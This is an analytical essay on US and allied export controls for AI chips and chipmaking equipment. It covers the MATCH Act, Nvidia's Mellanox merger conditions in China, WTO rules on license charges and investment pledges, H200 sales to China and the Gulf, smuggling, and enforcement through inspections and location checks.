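The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the country "will not be dictated to", according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill in Washington in June and, on the same visit, signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip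 and AI supply chains.

The bill could cost ASML a lot. The company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025, and a ban on servicing would affect machines that Chinese customers already own. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. By December 8 the House had added the MATCH Act to its annual defense bill, and Congress seemed likely to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg.

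Nothing public suggests that the Dutch government has asked ASML or its customers for money or investment. Its decisions on ASML look like ordinary licensing. If anyone mediated, it was the United States, which negotiated with the Dutch government to stop the sale even though neither the seller nor the buyer was American.

### Taiwan, Japan and South Korea

Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, whose Foreign Trade Act lets the government require permits for exports of strategic goods. The government also reviews chip companies' large investments abroad, which helps it keep the newest production processes in Taiwan. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organizations that Taiwanese companies cannot ship strategic goods to without a permit. The United States had restricted both companies for years, and Taiwan's decision fits the usual security purpose of export licenses.

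Taiwan next used its control over private chip sales as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. South Africa had been pressing it to move its representative office, a de facto embassy, out of the capital, Pretoria. In September 2025 Taiwan announced that companies would need approval to export many kinds of chips to South Africa, then suspended the measure within days, after South Africa asked for talks. Taiwan had cited national security as the reason for requiring approval, though no one had suggested that South African chip buyers had become more dangerous.

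Japan's trade ministry licenses exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. TRT World notes that Japan, like the Netherlands, joined the United States in restricting chipmaking equipment. In July 2023 the ministry began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of this equipment, with simpler procedures for exports to 42 friendly destinations. China is not among the 42, though the rule doesn't name it.

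In July 2019 Japan tightened export licensing against a friendly country, requiring individual licenses for three chemicals that South Korean companies, including Samsung, needed to make chips and screens. Japan said it had lost confidence in South Korea's export controls. South Korea called the measure retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for wartime forced labor. Japan denied this, but the timing of the later settlement supports South Korea's account. In March 2023 South Korea announced that a Korean foundation would pay the victims, and within weeks Japan lifted the restriction and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

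South Korea also controls exports of know-how. Its industrial technology law requires a company to get government approval before exporting a "national core technology" that it developed with public money, and the designated technologies include advanced memory chips. In the clearest example of a conditional approval, in December 2017 the government let LG Display take its technology for television panels to a new plant in Guangzhou, China. In return, the company was to use more Korean equipment there, make its next investment in South Korea and tighten security. Only the security condition addressed the risk that the technology would leak. The other two were meant to help South Korean industry, much as a demand for a chip factory in the United States would be meant to help American industry.

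### The terms China set for Nvidia and Mellanox

A buyer's government can also set terms. In March 2019 Nvidia agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment that lets thousands of processors work together. Because Mellanox sold a lot in China, the purchase needed approval from the Chinese market regulator, SAMR. This was the last approval outstanding, which gave SAMR considerable power over the terms. Qualcomm, another American chip company, had abandoned its purchase of the Dutch firm NXP in 2018 after failing to get Chinese clearance.

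SAMR had a genuine competition concern. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) reports that, in China, Nvidia had 95 to 100 percent of the market for the processors in question and Mellanox had 80 to 85 percent of the market for one kind of network equipment. A company that dominated both markets could force customers to take the two products together, or make its processors work badly with rivals' network equipment.

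The regulator approved the purchase on April 16, 2020, with seven conditions. Caixin Global's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia's $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020) reported that two were confidential. Akin Gump says neither SAMR nor its predecessor had redacted a published decision before. The public conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms and to keep its processor and networking teams apart. Nvidia also could not force customers to buy the products together, and had to keep them compatible with those of other suppliers.

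Another term, which went beyond competition, required Nvidia to let customers buy and stockpile up to a year's supply. Akin Gump believed that SAMR was partly thinking of future American export restrictions, which customers with a year's supply of processors would have some time to adapt to. The United States imposed its first controls on AI chips two and a half years later.

The conditions were to last at least six years. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US* reports that Nvidia could ask for their removal from April 2026, but that they bind the company until SAMR formally lifts them.

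Part of what SAMR had hidden came out in December 2026, after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a closed-door interview to the leaders of two House committees on December 2. John Moolenaar, who chairs one of the committees, then said Nvidia had agreed not to move critical technology to the United States. The promise sounds less dramatic in the transcript, released five days later. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia had agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel, which Teter said it already planned to do. In Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026), Teter explains that the Chinese side feared Nvidia would "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" and so cut off customers in China.

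That fear made legal sense, because American export rules would cover a design developed in California more readily than one developed in Israel. But the foreign direct product rule limited the protection gained by developing it in Israel. The promise appears to be one of the two confidential conditions, since Teter described a concession that the documents redact. The other condition remains unknown.

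The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) calls this a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party". It was a merger condition that Nvidia negotiated with a regulator, which had publicly disclosed that two conditions were missing. Still, American officials judging Nvidia's exports would surely have wanted to know that the company had made a promise to Beijing about where it kept its engineers.

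The supply condition has since come into conflict with American export controls, which limit what Nvidia can supply. Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) reports that SAMR announced its preliminary finding against the company in September 2025, while American and Chinese officials were negotiating over tariffs in Madrid. SAMR has not issued a final finding, so it can still use the case to pressure Nvidia.

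AMD faced terms similar to Nvidia's when it bought the American chip designer Xilinx. SAMR required AMD to offer Chinese customers prices no less favorable than before, according to Clifford Chance's *Overview of recent FRAND remedies in China* (2022). AMD also had to maintain its investment in Chinese research on processors. China was therefore using merger control to demand local investment before the United States made such demands in its chip diplomacy.

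### China's controls on its own technology

China also controls what its own companies send abroad. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. TikTok's Chinese owner then needed permission from both governments for any sale that included the algorithm.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company would therefore need a license to install such a model in a customer's data center in Jakarta, but not to run it in China and answer requests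 from Jakarta. BIS's November rule, by contrast, restricts chips based on who will use them remotely.

China's draft export rules exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration gives officials a chance to intervene before a deal happens, but it is too early to tell whether Beijing will ask for anything in return for approval.

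### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 member states, is the main international body for controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on common lists of items to control and exchange information about exports, including some license refusals. Each member decides for itself whether to issue a license. CoCom, which Wassenaar replaced, was much stricter because any member could block another's sale of an embargoed item.

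If the United States refuses to let a company ship a listed machine to a buyer in Vietnam, Japan may still license a similar sale by a Japanese company. Japan is supposed to inform the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement in some such cases, but they can't overrule its decision. The arrangement doesn't cover payments or investment pledges, so a member can charge for a license without breaking its rules.

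Wassenaar is also an awkward forum for chip controls. Taiwan and China are not members. Russia is a member and can block additions to the control lists, because decisions require consensus. This is one reason the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking equipment through national measures, which they coordinated in private.

### What the trade agreement forbids

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO oversees, limits how governments may restrict exports. The United States, China, Taiwan, the European Union and the Gulf states are all WTO members. GATT covers goods, including chips and lithography machines, but mostly doesn't cover the transfers of know-how in China's draft.

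Article XI of the GATT forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports, including through export licenses, except by "duties, taxes or other charges". The drafters preferred taxes to bans because a tax is visible and a buyer willing to pay it can still get the goods. The GATT sets no ceiling on export taxes, but a member can promise to limit its own, as China did for most products when it joined the WTO in 2001.

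Article VIII limits fees connected with importing or exporting, including licensing fees, to "the approximate cost of services rendered" and bars using them to raise revenue. Import and export duties are exempt. In 1988 GATT members adopted a panel report against an American customs processing fee, which was initially 0.22 percent of a shipment's value. At that rate, the fee on a shipment of 10,000 H200s at $30,000 each would be $660,000, surely more than the cost of processing it. Congress later capped the fee.

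A member that breaks these rules can invoke Article XXI, which permits action that a government "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must fall into one of a few categories, which include restrictions on trade in goods meant, directly or indirectly, to supply a military establishment, and measures taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

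For seventy years it was unclear whether a panel could review such a claim. Then Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing Russia on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia said Article XXI left the matter entirely to Russia, and the United States, though not a party, supported that reading. The panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, latent conflict, or heightened tension or crisis. It then asked whether Russia had stated its security interests in good faith and whether the measures could plausibly protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine after 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency and the restrictions were "not implausible" as a response.

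### A refusal, a charge and a bargain

If BIS refuses to license H200s for a company in Shanghai, the refusal counts as an export restriction under Article XI, and the United States needs the security exception to justify it. China made roughly this complaint about the first American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and no panel appears to have ruled on it. The security defense is strong if the buyer is an army laboratory. If the buyer is a ride-hailing company, the United States would have to argue that China's policy of sharing civilian advances with the military makes any large buyer an indirect supplier, or that relations with China amount to an emergency. In a 2022 case about labels on goods from Hong Kong, a panel found that American concerns over China's conduct there were not grave enough to count as an emergency. Chip controls are much more closely related to defense than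 labels are, so the United States would have a better case this time, but it could still lose.

A 25 percent charge is easiest to defend under GATT as an export tax, but the US Constitution forbids export taxes. Such a tax would satisfy Article XI and would not be subject to the cost limit in Article VIII. It would still have to comply with Article I, which requires a member to treat exports to all other members alike, so a tax on chips for China alone would need the security exception. The 15 percent share of H20 sales has the same problem, and if it was a license fee rather than a tax, it also breaks Article VIII.

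The duty on the H200 is an import duty, and the United States agreed in the Information Technology Agreement of 1996 to charge no duty on semiconductors. Taiwan, where the chips come from, could complain that they now face a 25 percent duty. China might add that the chips are only in transit through the United States. Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade exempts goods in transit from customs duties, and it defines transit as part of a journey that begins and ends abroad. An H200 that travels from Taiwan to an American laboratory and on to Shanghai comes close to meeting that definition, although the United States would reply that the importer formally enters it into the American market.

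The United States would then invoke national security again, and its record with that defense is poor. In 2022, WTO panels ruled against the steel and aluminum duties that Trump had imposed under Section 232, the same law he used for chips. The panels found that a worldwide metal surplus was not an emergency in international relations. Dependence on foreign chip factories is a more serious concern of the same kind.

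A license traded for investment has the least support in the treaty text. A promise to build a data center is not a duty, tax or charge, so the exception in Article XI doesn't cover it. A WTO ruling also weighs against it. Argentina used to require companies, often without any written rule, to do something for its economy in exchange for permission to import, such as investing there or exporting as much as they imported. Some car importers agreed to export wine or rice. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained, and in 2015 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a ruling that these demands violated Article XI. The case concerned imports, but the same sentence of Article XI governs exports.

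The UAE is unlikely to bring such a case, because it received its chips. A poorer WTO member might have more reason to. If BIS gave Abu Dhabi access in return for investment but made the poorer member apply for licenses, that member could argue that the United States had given one destination an advantage that Article I extends to all members.

### Does taking money weaken the security defense?

Taking money probably weakens the essential security defense, though less when the United States is defending a refusal to allow a sale than when it is defending the charge itself. China could argue that the United States can't consider a chip a threat to its essential security if it will allow the same chip to be sold to the same customer in exchange for 25 percent of the price. The argument has some force, because a panel would look at whether the United States acted in good faith, and a public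 charge suggests that revenue was part of the reason for the restriction.

Governments often accept risks in return for benefits, and Article XXI lets each government judge what is necessary to protect its security. The United States could say that it would allow only a limited number of chips, to screened buyers, after testing, and that it would refuse to allow newer chips at any price. A panel could find each of these measures a plausible way to protect security. The $7,500 charge would be harder to justify on those grounds. The best argument for it is that it slows the growth of Chinese computing power by making it more expensive, but this would be more convincing if Nvidia passed the cost on to its customers.

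An investment pledge raises the same doubt, because money for a data center in Texas does not stop chips from being diverted from Abu Dhabi. The United States could claim that the investment strengthens its position in a technological contest, but the panel in the Russian case warned against presenting economic interests as security interests. The further a demand is from defense, the more fully a government must explain it.

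A ruling against the United States might change little. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, largely because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did over the steel duties.

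## Does selling under conditions protect security better than refusing to sell?

Refusing to sell probably protects American security better if the buyer is in China, because China can't make enough advanced chips and every one it imports adds to its supply. For a buyer in a partner state such as the UAE, a conditional sale can be better, as long as someone can check where the chips are and who uses them.

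The case for conditional sales to China depends on five premises: Chinese buyers will stay dependent on American technology, Chinese chipmakers will lose revenue, selling older chips will leave the American lead intact, legal sales will reduce smuggling, and Washington can enforce its conditions. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and preserve American leverage over AI technology, according to TechRadar. Nvidia said that offering the H200 to vetted customers "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America", while several Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure", according to TechInformed. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former Asia adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the administration was on the "wrong track", according to Axios.

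Some participants in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia earns revenue from the sales. Anthropic, an American AI developer, argues against giving China access to American computing power and competes with Chinese labs.

### What "six times as powerful" means

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Such estimates usually compare how many calculations per second two chips can do on numbers of the same length.

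TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) rates the H200 as 13 times as fast as the H20, at 3,958 trillion operations per second compared with 296 trillion. The H200 figure appears to include a shortcut that lets the chip skip some zeros, and the H20 figure doesn't. Without the shortcut, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 6.7 times as many as the H20.

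The table below compares five chips, with calculating speed given as a multiple of an H100's. The H20 figures are based on Nvidia's specifications. The rest come from IFP and the research group Epoch AI, or are derived from their figures.

| Chip | Calculating speed (H100 = 1) | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 0.5 | 4.0 |
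| Nvidia H200 | About 1 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 2.5 | 8.0 |

Calculating speed matters most for training a model, while memory speed usually matters more for running one. The H200 calculates far faster than the H20, but its memory is only a fifth faster, so "six times" greatly overstates the difference for a company that mainly wants to answer users' questions.

The estimate also leaves out price. IFP calculates that an H200 delivers about 70 percent as much training per dollar as a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A Chinese lab could therefore match an American training cluster by buying more H200s, at an extra cost of about 50 percent. But Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which H200s can't. If developers learn to train models that way, the H200's value per dollar falls to about 20 percent of the B300's. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no leading lab doing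 so at scale.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by more in practice than in their specifications, because Nvidia's more mature software uses more of each chip's computing capacity. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips into one system.

### Would Chinese companies stay dependent?

Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another chip takes time and skilled engineers. Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to stay on CUDA. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues more generally that "the country with the largest ecosystem will win".

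DeepSeek has already done much of the work of moving to Huawei chips. On December 1, 2026, it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, and said the system was handling substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over a two-hour snapshot, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, or fragments of text. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream then produced about 138 tokens per second. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and answers were faster because the system had already processed and stored most of the input. Still, they show a commercial service running on Huawei chips, and other companies can now copy the code. DeepSeek said it wanted to help them do so, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference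 code* (Chu, 2026).

Supporters of sales can point out that DeepSeek had a strong reason to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek could not buy the computing power it needed, and they expected it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. A steadier supply of Nvidia chips might have slowed the switch.

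However, DeepSeek finished this work while BIS was licensing H200s for other Chinese companies, and Beijing seems determined to prevent dependence on American chips whatever Washington does. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese officials considered limiting each company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to its purchases of domestic chips. Under such a rule, more Nvidia sales could mean more orders for Huawei. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp in the Chinese debate, but that camp wants American chips to speed up China's AI progress, which is what opponents of the sales fear.

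DeepSeek's announcement is about running models, and Chinese companies have found it harder to replace American chips for training. When DeepSeek released its V4 model, the South China Morning Post reported that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips to train. Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of the smaller V4-Flash, according to Baptista. The code DeepSeek released in December also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the company has kept both options. That helps Nvidia somewhat, but Washington has little leverage over a customer that can switch suppliers.

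### Do Chinese chipmakers lose revenue?

According to Axios, Nvidia argues that its critics are "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", including companies on US blacklists, of which Huawei is the obvious example. The argument is that if Tencent buys an H200, Huawei loses an order and some of the money it would have spent on its next chip. TechRadar reports that the administration considered options ranging from a complete ban to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei.

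The argument that competing sales take business from Huawei is strongest if Huawei has chips it can't sell. At present, demand for its chips seems to exceed supply. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off its plans to sell chips abroad. A manufacturer that can sell everything it makes loses few sales when a competitor arrives, though it may have to accept lower prices.

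Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100 equivalents. The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced chips need. Epoch AI thinks about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Money from domestic customers can help Chinese suppliers build more memory factories, but not quickly.

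Nvidia's argument could become stronger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. If Huawei then has chips to spare, it would lose more sales to American competition. Even so, Beijing can guarantee Huawei orders by telling state bodies and large companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Does an older chip leave the American lead intact?

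A lot depends on how many chips are sold. IFP's December 2025 study estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain between 21 and 49 times as much new computing power in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 exports would cut that advantage to between 6.7 times and near parity. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

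BIS has limited exports. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the 50 percent cap could permit up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the AI chips China could make that year. By Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output, a million H200s, each about as fast as an H100, would have only slightly more computing power than the chips Huawei makes in a year. The roughly 580,000 that BIS had approved by May 2026 would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's annual output, and the 110,000 or fewer that customers seem to have paid for by October would equal about an eighth.

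Such numbers can be compared with the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales at the time to infer which chips probably filled them. At that size, Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the data center will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

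This comparison gives some support to the case for sales, because all the approved H200s together would have only about half the capacity of Colossus 2 and so would hardly threaten America's overall lead. It gives more support to the case against sales, because it shows how scarce computing power is in China. The H200s that Nvidia has already sold there may have more capacity than the whole Horinger site. David Feith says in testimony published by the Hudson Institute that the best Nvidia chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If so, American chips will become more valuable to China.

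Security also depends on whether China's military has enough chips for its own uses, not only on the size of the U.S. lead. A Chinese military laboratory that wants to analyze battlefield data needs enough chips for that task, however many more the United States has. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which shows the armed forces trying to use AI in command, communications, cyber operations and intelligence. The case for sales is stronger for commercial competition, where having more chips than the other side matters a lot.

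Brookings finds that Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more, and attributes the gap to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year. A lab that can't afford more chips gains little from permission to buy them. Still, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their lack of computing power in the short term.

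Sales can also shrink the American lead by reducing the supply of chips to American customers, because chip factories are fully booked. IFP found only weak evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s would deprive American customers, who had mostly moved on to newer chips. But making 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, which are more powerful and use the same memory, and the United States would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, which at that rate would have delayed about 188,000 B200s.

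### Does a legal supply reduce smuggling?

A company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for one. This argument is reasonable for the H200 but doesn't extend to better chips. In its estimates, IFP assumed that China would keep smuggling Blackwells if it could buy only H200s legally, and would stop if the United States allowed sales of a weakened Blackwell. Buyers that BIS would never approve, such as military laboratories, would also still need smugglers.

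In 2025 the Center for a New American Security judged in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smuggling had probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. TechInformed reported that when Trump announced the H200 policy that December, US prosecutors were pursuing a network that had tried to move at least $160 million of H100s and H200s abroad. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips.

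Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China this way. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes Huang's testimony in December 2026 as his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling. He told senators he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

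Most of these events came before the H200 policy, so they can't show whether legal sales reduce smuggling. Huang spoke of smuggling in the present tense, which suggests that the policy hasn't ended it. But this is a poor test of legal sales, because Beijing let in so few legal H200s that Chinese buyers who wanted more still had a reason to buy smuggled ones. If Beijing keeps the legal supply small, Washington can do little to get buyers to replace smuggled chips with legal ones.

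### Can anyone enforce the conditions?

Enforcement is fairly easy before export, when a laboratory can test whether a chip is what the exporter says it is and BIS can refuse the next license. It gets much harder after delivery. NPR reports that Huang told senators Nvidia can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. That is awkward for the policy's supporters, since BIS relies on exporters to certify facts about their customers. At the same hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be entrusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

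A few inspectors may be enough to check that chips are still in a building. Suppose a data center in Johor has 10,000 H200s in 1,250 servers, and the operator has secretly sold 50 of the servers. An inspector who picks 50 of the 1,250 at random and checks their serial numbers has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector must be able to enter the building, choose the servers and trust the serial numbers. Megaspeed was reluctant to let even its own supplier look, which suggests that access may be a bigger problem than staffing. There seems to be no public count of the sites in China with licensed H200s that American officials have visited.

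Finding out who uses the chips is even harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without a scheme that makes providers identify their customers. BIS requires such screening for H200s, but a Chinese cloud company reporting its customers to BIS has reason to leave some out, and the Chinese government could order it to.

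A location check on the chip itself could replace some inspections. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because light travels about 3,000 kilometers in that time and the signal has to go both ways. The chip could be in Johor but not in China, which is more than 1,500 kilometers away even at its nearest point. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay a reply from the next town as much as distance delays one from Shenzhen.

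This kind of check, which the proposed Chip Security Act would encourage or require, has other limits. Smugglers can disconnect a chip so that it never replies, which would justify a visit but not prove diversion, since operators also switch chips off for repairs. Anyone who managed to extract the secret key could reply from somewhere else. A location check also does not show who is using the chip remotely, so a chip that never leaves Johor can pass every check while it trains a model for a company in Beijing.

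A location check would help even less with H200s that BIS has licensed for Shanghai. It could show that a chip was still near the city, but it couldn't distinguish Tencent's building from a military laboratory across town. Location checks are therefore more useful for keeping chips out of China than for enforcing conditions on chips already there.

### Does a payment make a sale safer?

A payment can improve security by raising the price of chips so the buyer gets fewer. A Chinese company with $3 billion to spend could buy 100,000 H200s at $30,000 each, but only 75,000 if Nvidia passed on the whole charge by raising the price to $40,000. In December 2025, TechInsights thought chips were scarce enough for Nvidia to do this.

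Nvidia says it hasn't been able to pass the charge on to buyers, so the charge has reduced its profit rather than the number of chips that Chinese companies can afford. A higher price would also undermine the supporters' own argument, because it would make Huawei's chips cheaper by comparison and send business to the competitor that the sales are supposed to weaken.

The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, since the Treasury can expect the money only if BIS approves them. An official who has doubts about an order for 75,000 chips knows that a refusal could cost the government more than half a billion dollars. This is a bad incentive, because the government would receive as much from a dangerous buyer as from a safe one.

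This effect is easy to exaggerate. The money goes to the Treasury rather than to BIS, and even the $4.35 billion that the approved H200s might have raised is less than 0.1 percent of annual federal revenue. The political incentive may be stronger, since a president who has presented the payment as a benefit for the country won't want to explain why it never arrived. The case that a charge improves security would be stronger if the money paid for inspections, but customs duties don't automatically fund BIS.

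A concession can sometimes help security more than a payment. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart shipments of materials that American supply chains needed. If those materials go into American weapons, the exchange brings a security benefit that cash does not. Whether that benefit justifies selling the chips depends on how quickly the United States could find other suppliers.

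### A strategic rival and a partner state

In sales to China, the main danger is that a military or government the United States regards as a threat will use the chips as designed, and better inspections reduce that danger only a little. Good conditions can address the main US concerns about sales to the UAE, which are that someone else will get the chips or use them remotely.

The argument about dependence is also more convincing for partners. The UAE has no chipmaker like Huawei to protect, and it can't easily buy enough advanced chips from China while Huawei lacks enough for its customers at home. It may be able to rent them, since TechNode reported on December 1, 2026 that Huawei Cloud was bringing Ascend 950 computing to overseas markets. The shortage supports both sides of the debate. It means that selling American chips gives Washington leverage over Abu Dhabi, but also that Washington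 can insist on inspections because it needn't hurry to sell before China does.

Computing power in a partner state can also serve American companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, but limited grid capacity, permit rules and political opposition increasingly hold back new ones at home. A data center in Abu Dhabi that rents most of its chips to OpenAI may therefore strengthen the United States. But chips installed there aren't available to American data centers. CNAS (2026) argues that the chip shortage gives the United States more reason to put every chip to its most valuable use, which could mean refusing some sales to partner states.

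Refusing some sales to partners can also protect security. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the Biden administration's country quotas were meant to leave fewer surplus chips that could eventually reach China. A quota limits how many chips can be diverted even when inspectors miss something. Conditional licenses allow more trade but depend on the checks, and the public can't judge those checks in the Gulf because the governments have kept most of the security terms secret.

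Promises to let inspectors in, accept location checks and identify remote customers are more useful than investment pledges, which don't fill that gap. The UAE is only one kind of partner. Malaysia and Singapore are friendly countries with large data center industries, and BIS still added both to its license list in November because of the risk of diversion. Decisions about sales there should depend more on the quality of the checks than on how friendly the government is.

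## What do negotiated sales do to the licensing agency and to Congress's control?

When a president or cabinet secretary has already agreed to a chip sale, BIS still reviews the application but cannot easily refuse it. Congress has usually learned the terms of these sales late. In December 2026 its leaders agreed on a defense bill that would ban exports of the best chips to China and require notice before BIS licensed weaker ones. Neither chamber had voted on that text by December 9.

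### A promise before the review

Trump announced the H200 sales five weeks before BIS released the rule that made approval likely, so reviewers from other departments considered applications after he had announced the general outcome. The Qatar deal goes further because it runs through 2028, and some of the chips on sale by then may not exist yet, so nobody can have reviewed them.

The review still matters, since BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China.

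Reviewers lose the ability to object on policy grounds. Suppose a Defense Department analyst believes that Tencent should get no H200s at all, however good its security. Before January 2026, the presumption of denial supported that view. Now the analyst needs an objection to the particular order, such as a suspicious reseller. Even a good objection may be unwelcome if a refusal would embarrass the president. Nvidia knows this, which weakens BIS's position when it asks for tighter conditions.

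### The pressure on BIS staff

The most direct evidence of interference is a November 2026 report about Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter, who said Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026), two of them said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Stanciuc includes no reply from the Commerce Department and notes that her outlet had not verified the report.

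BIS's procedural rules allow it to overrule another department, which can then appeal. If the objecting departments could have appealed but didn't, BIS acted within its rules. If Kessler had licenses issued before they could appeal, he bypassed the other departments' main protection. The public accounts don't show which happened.

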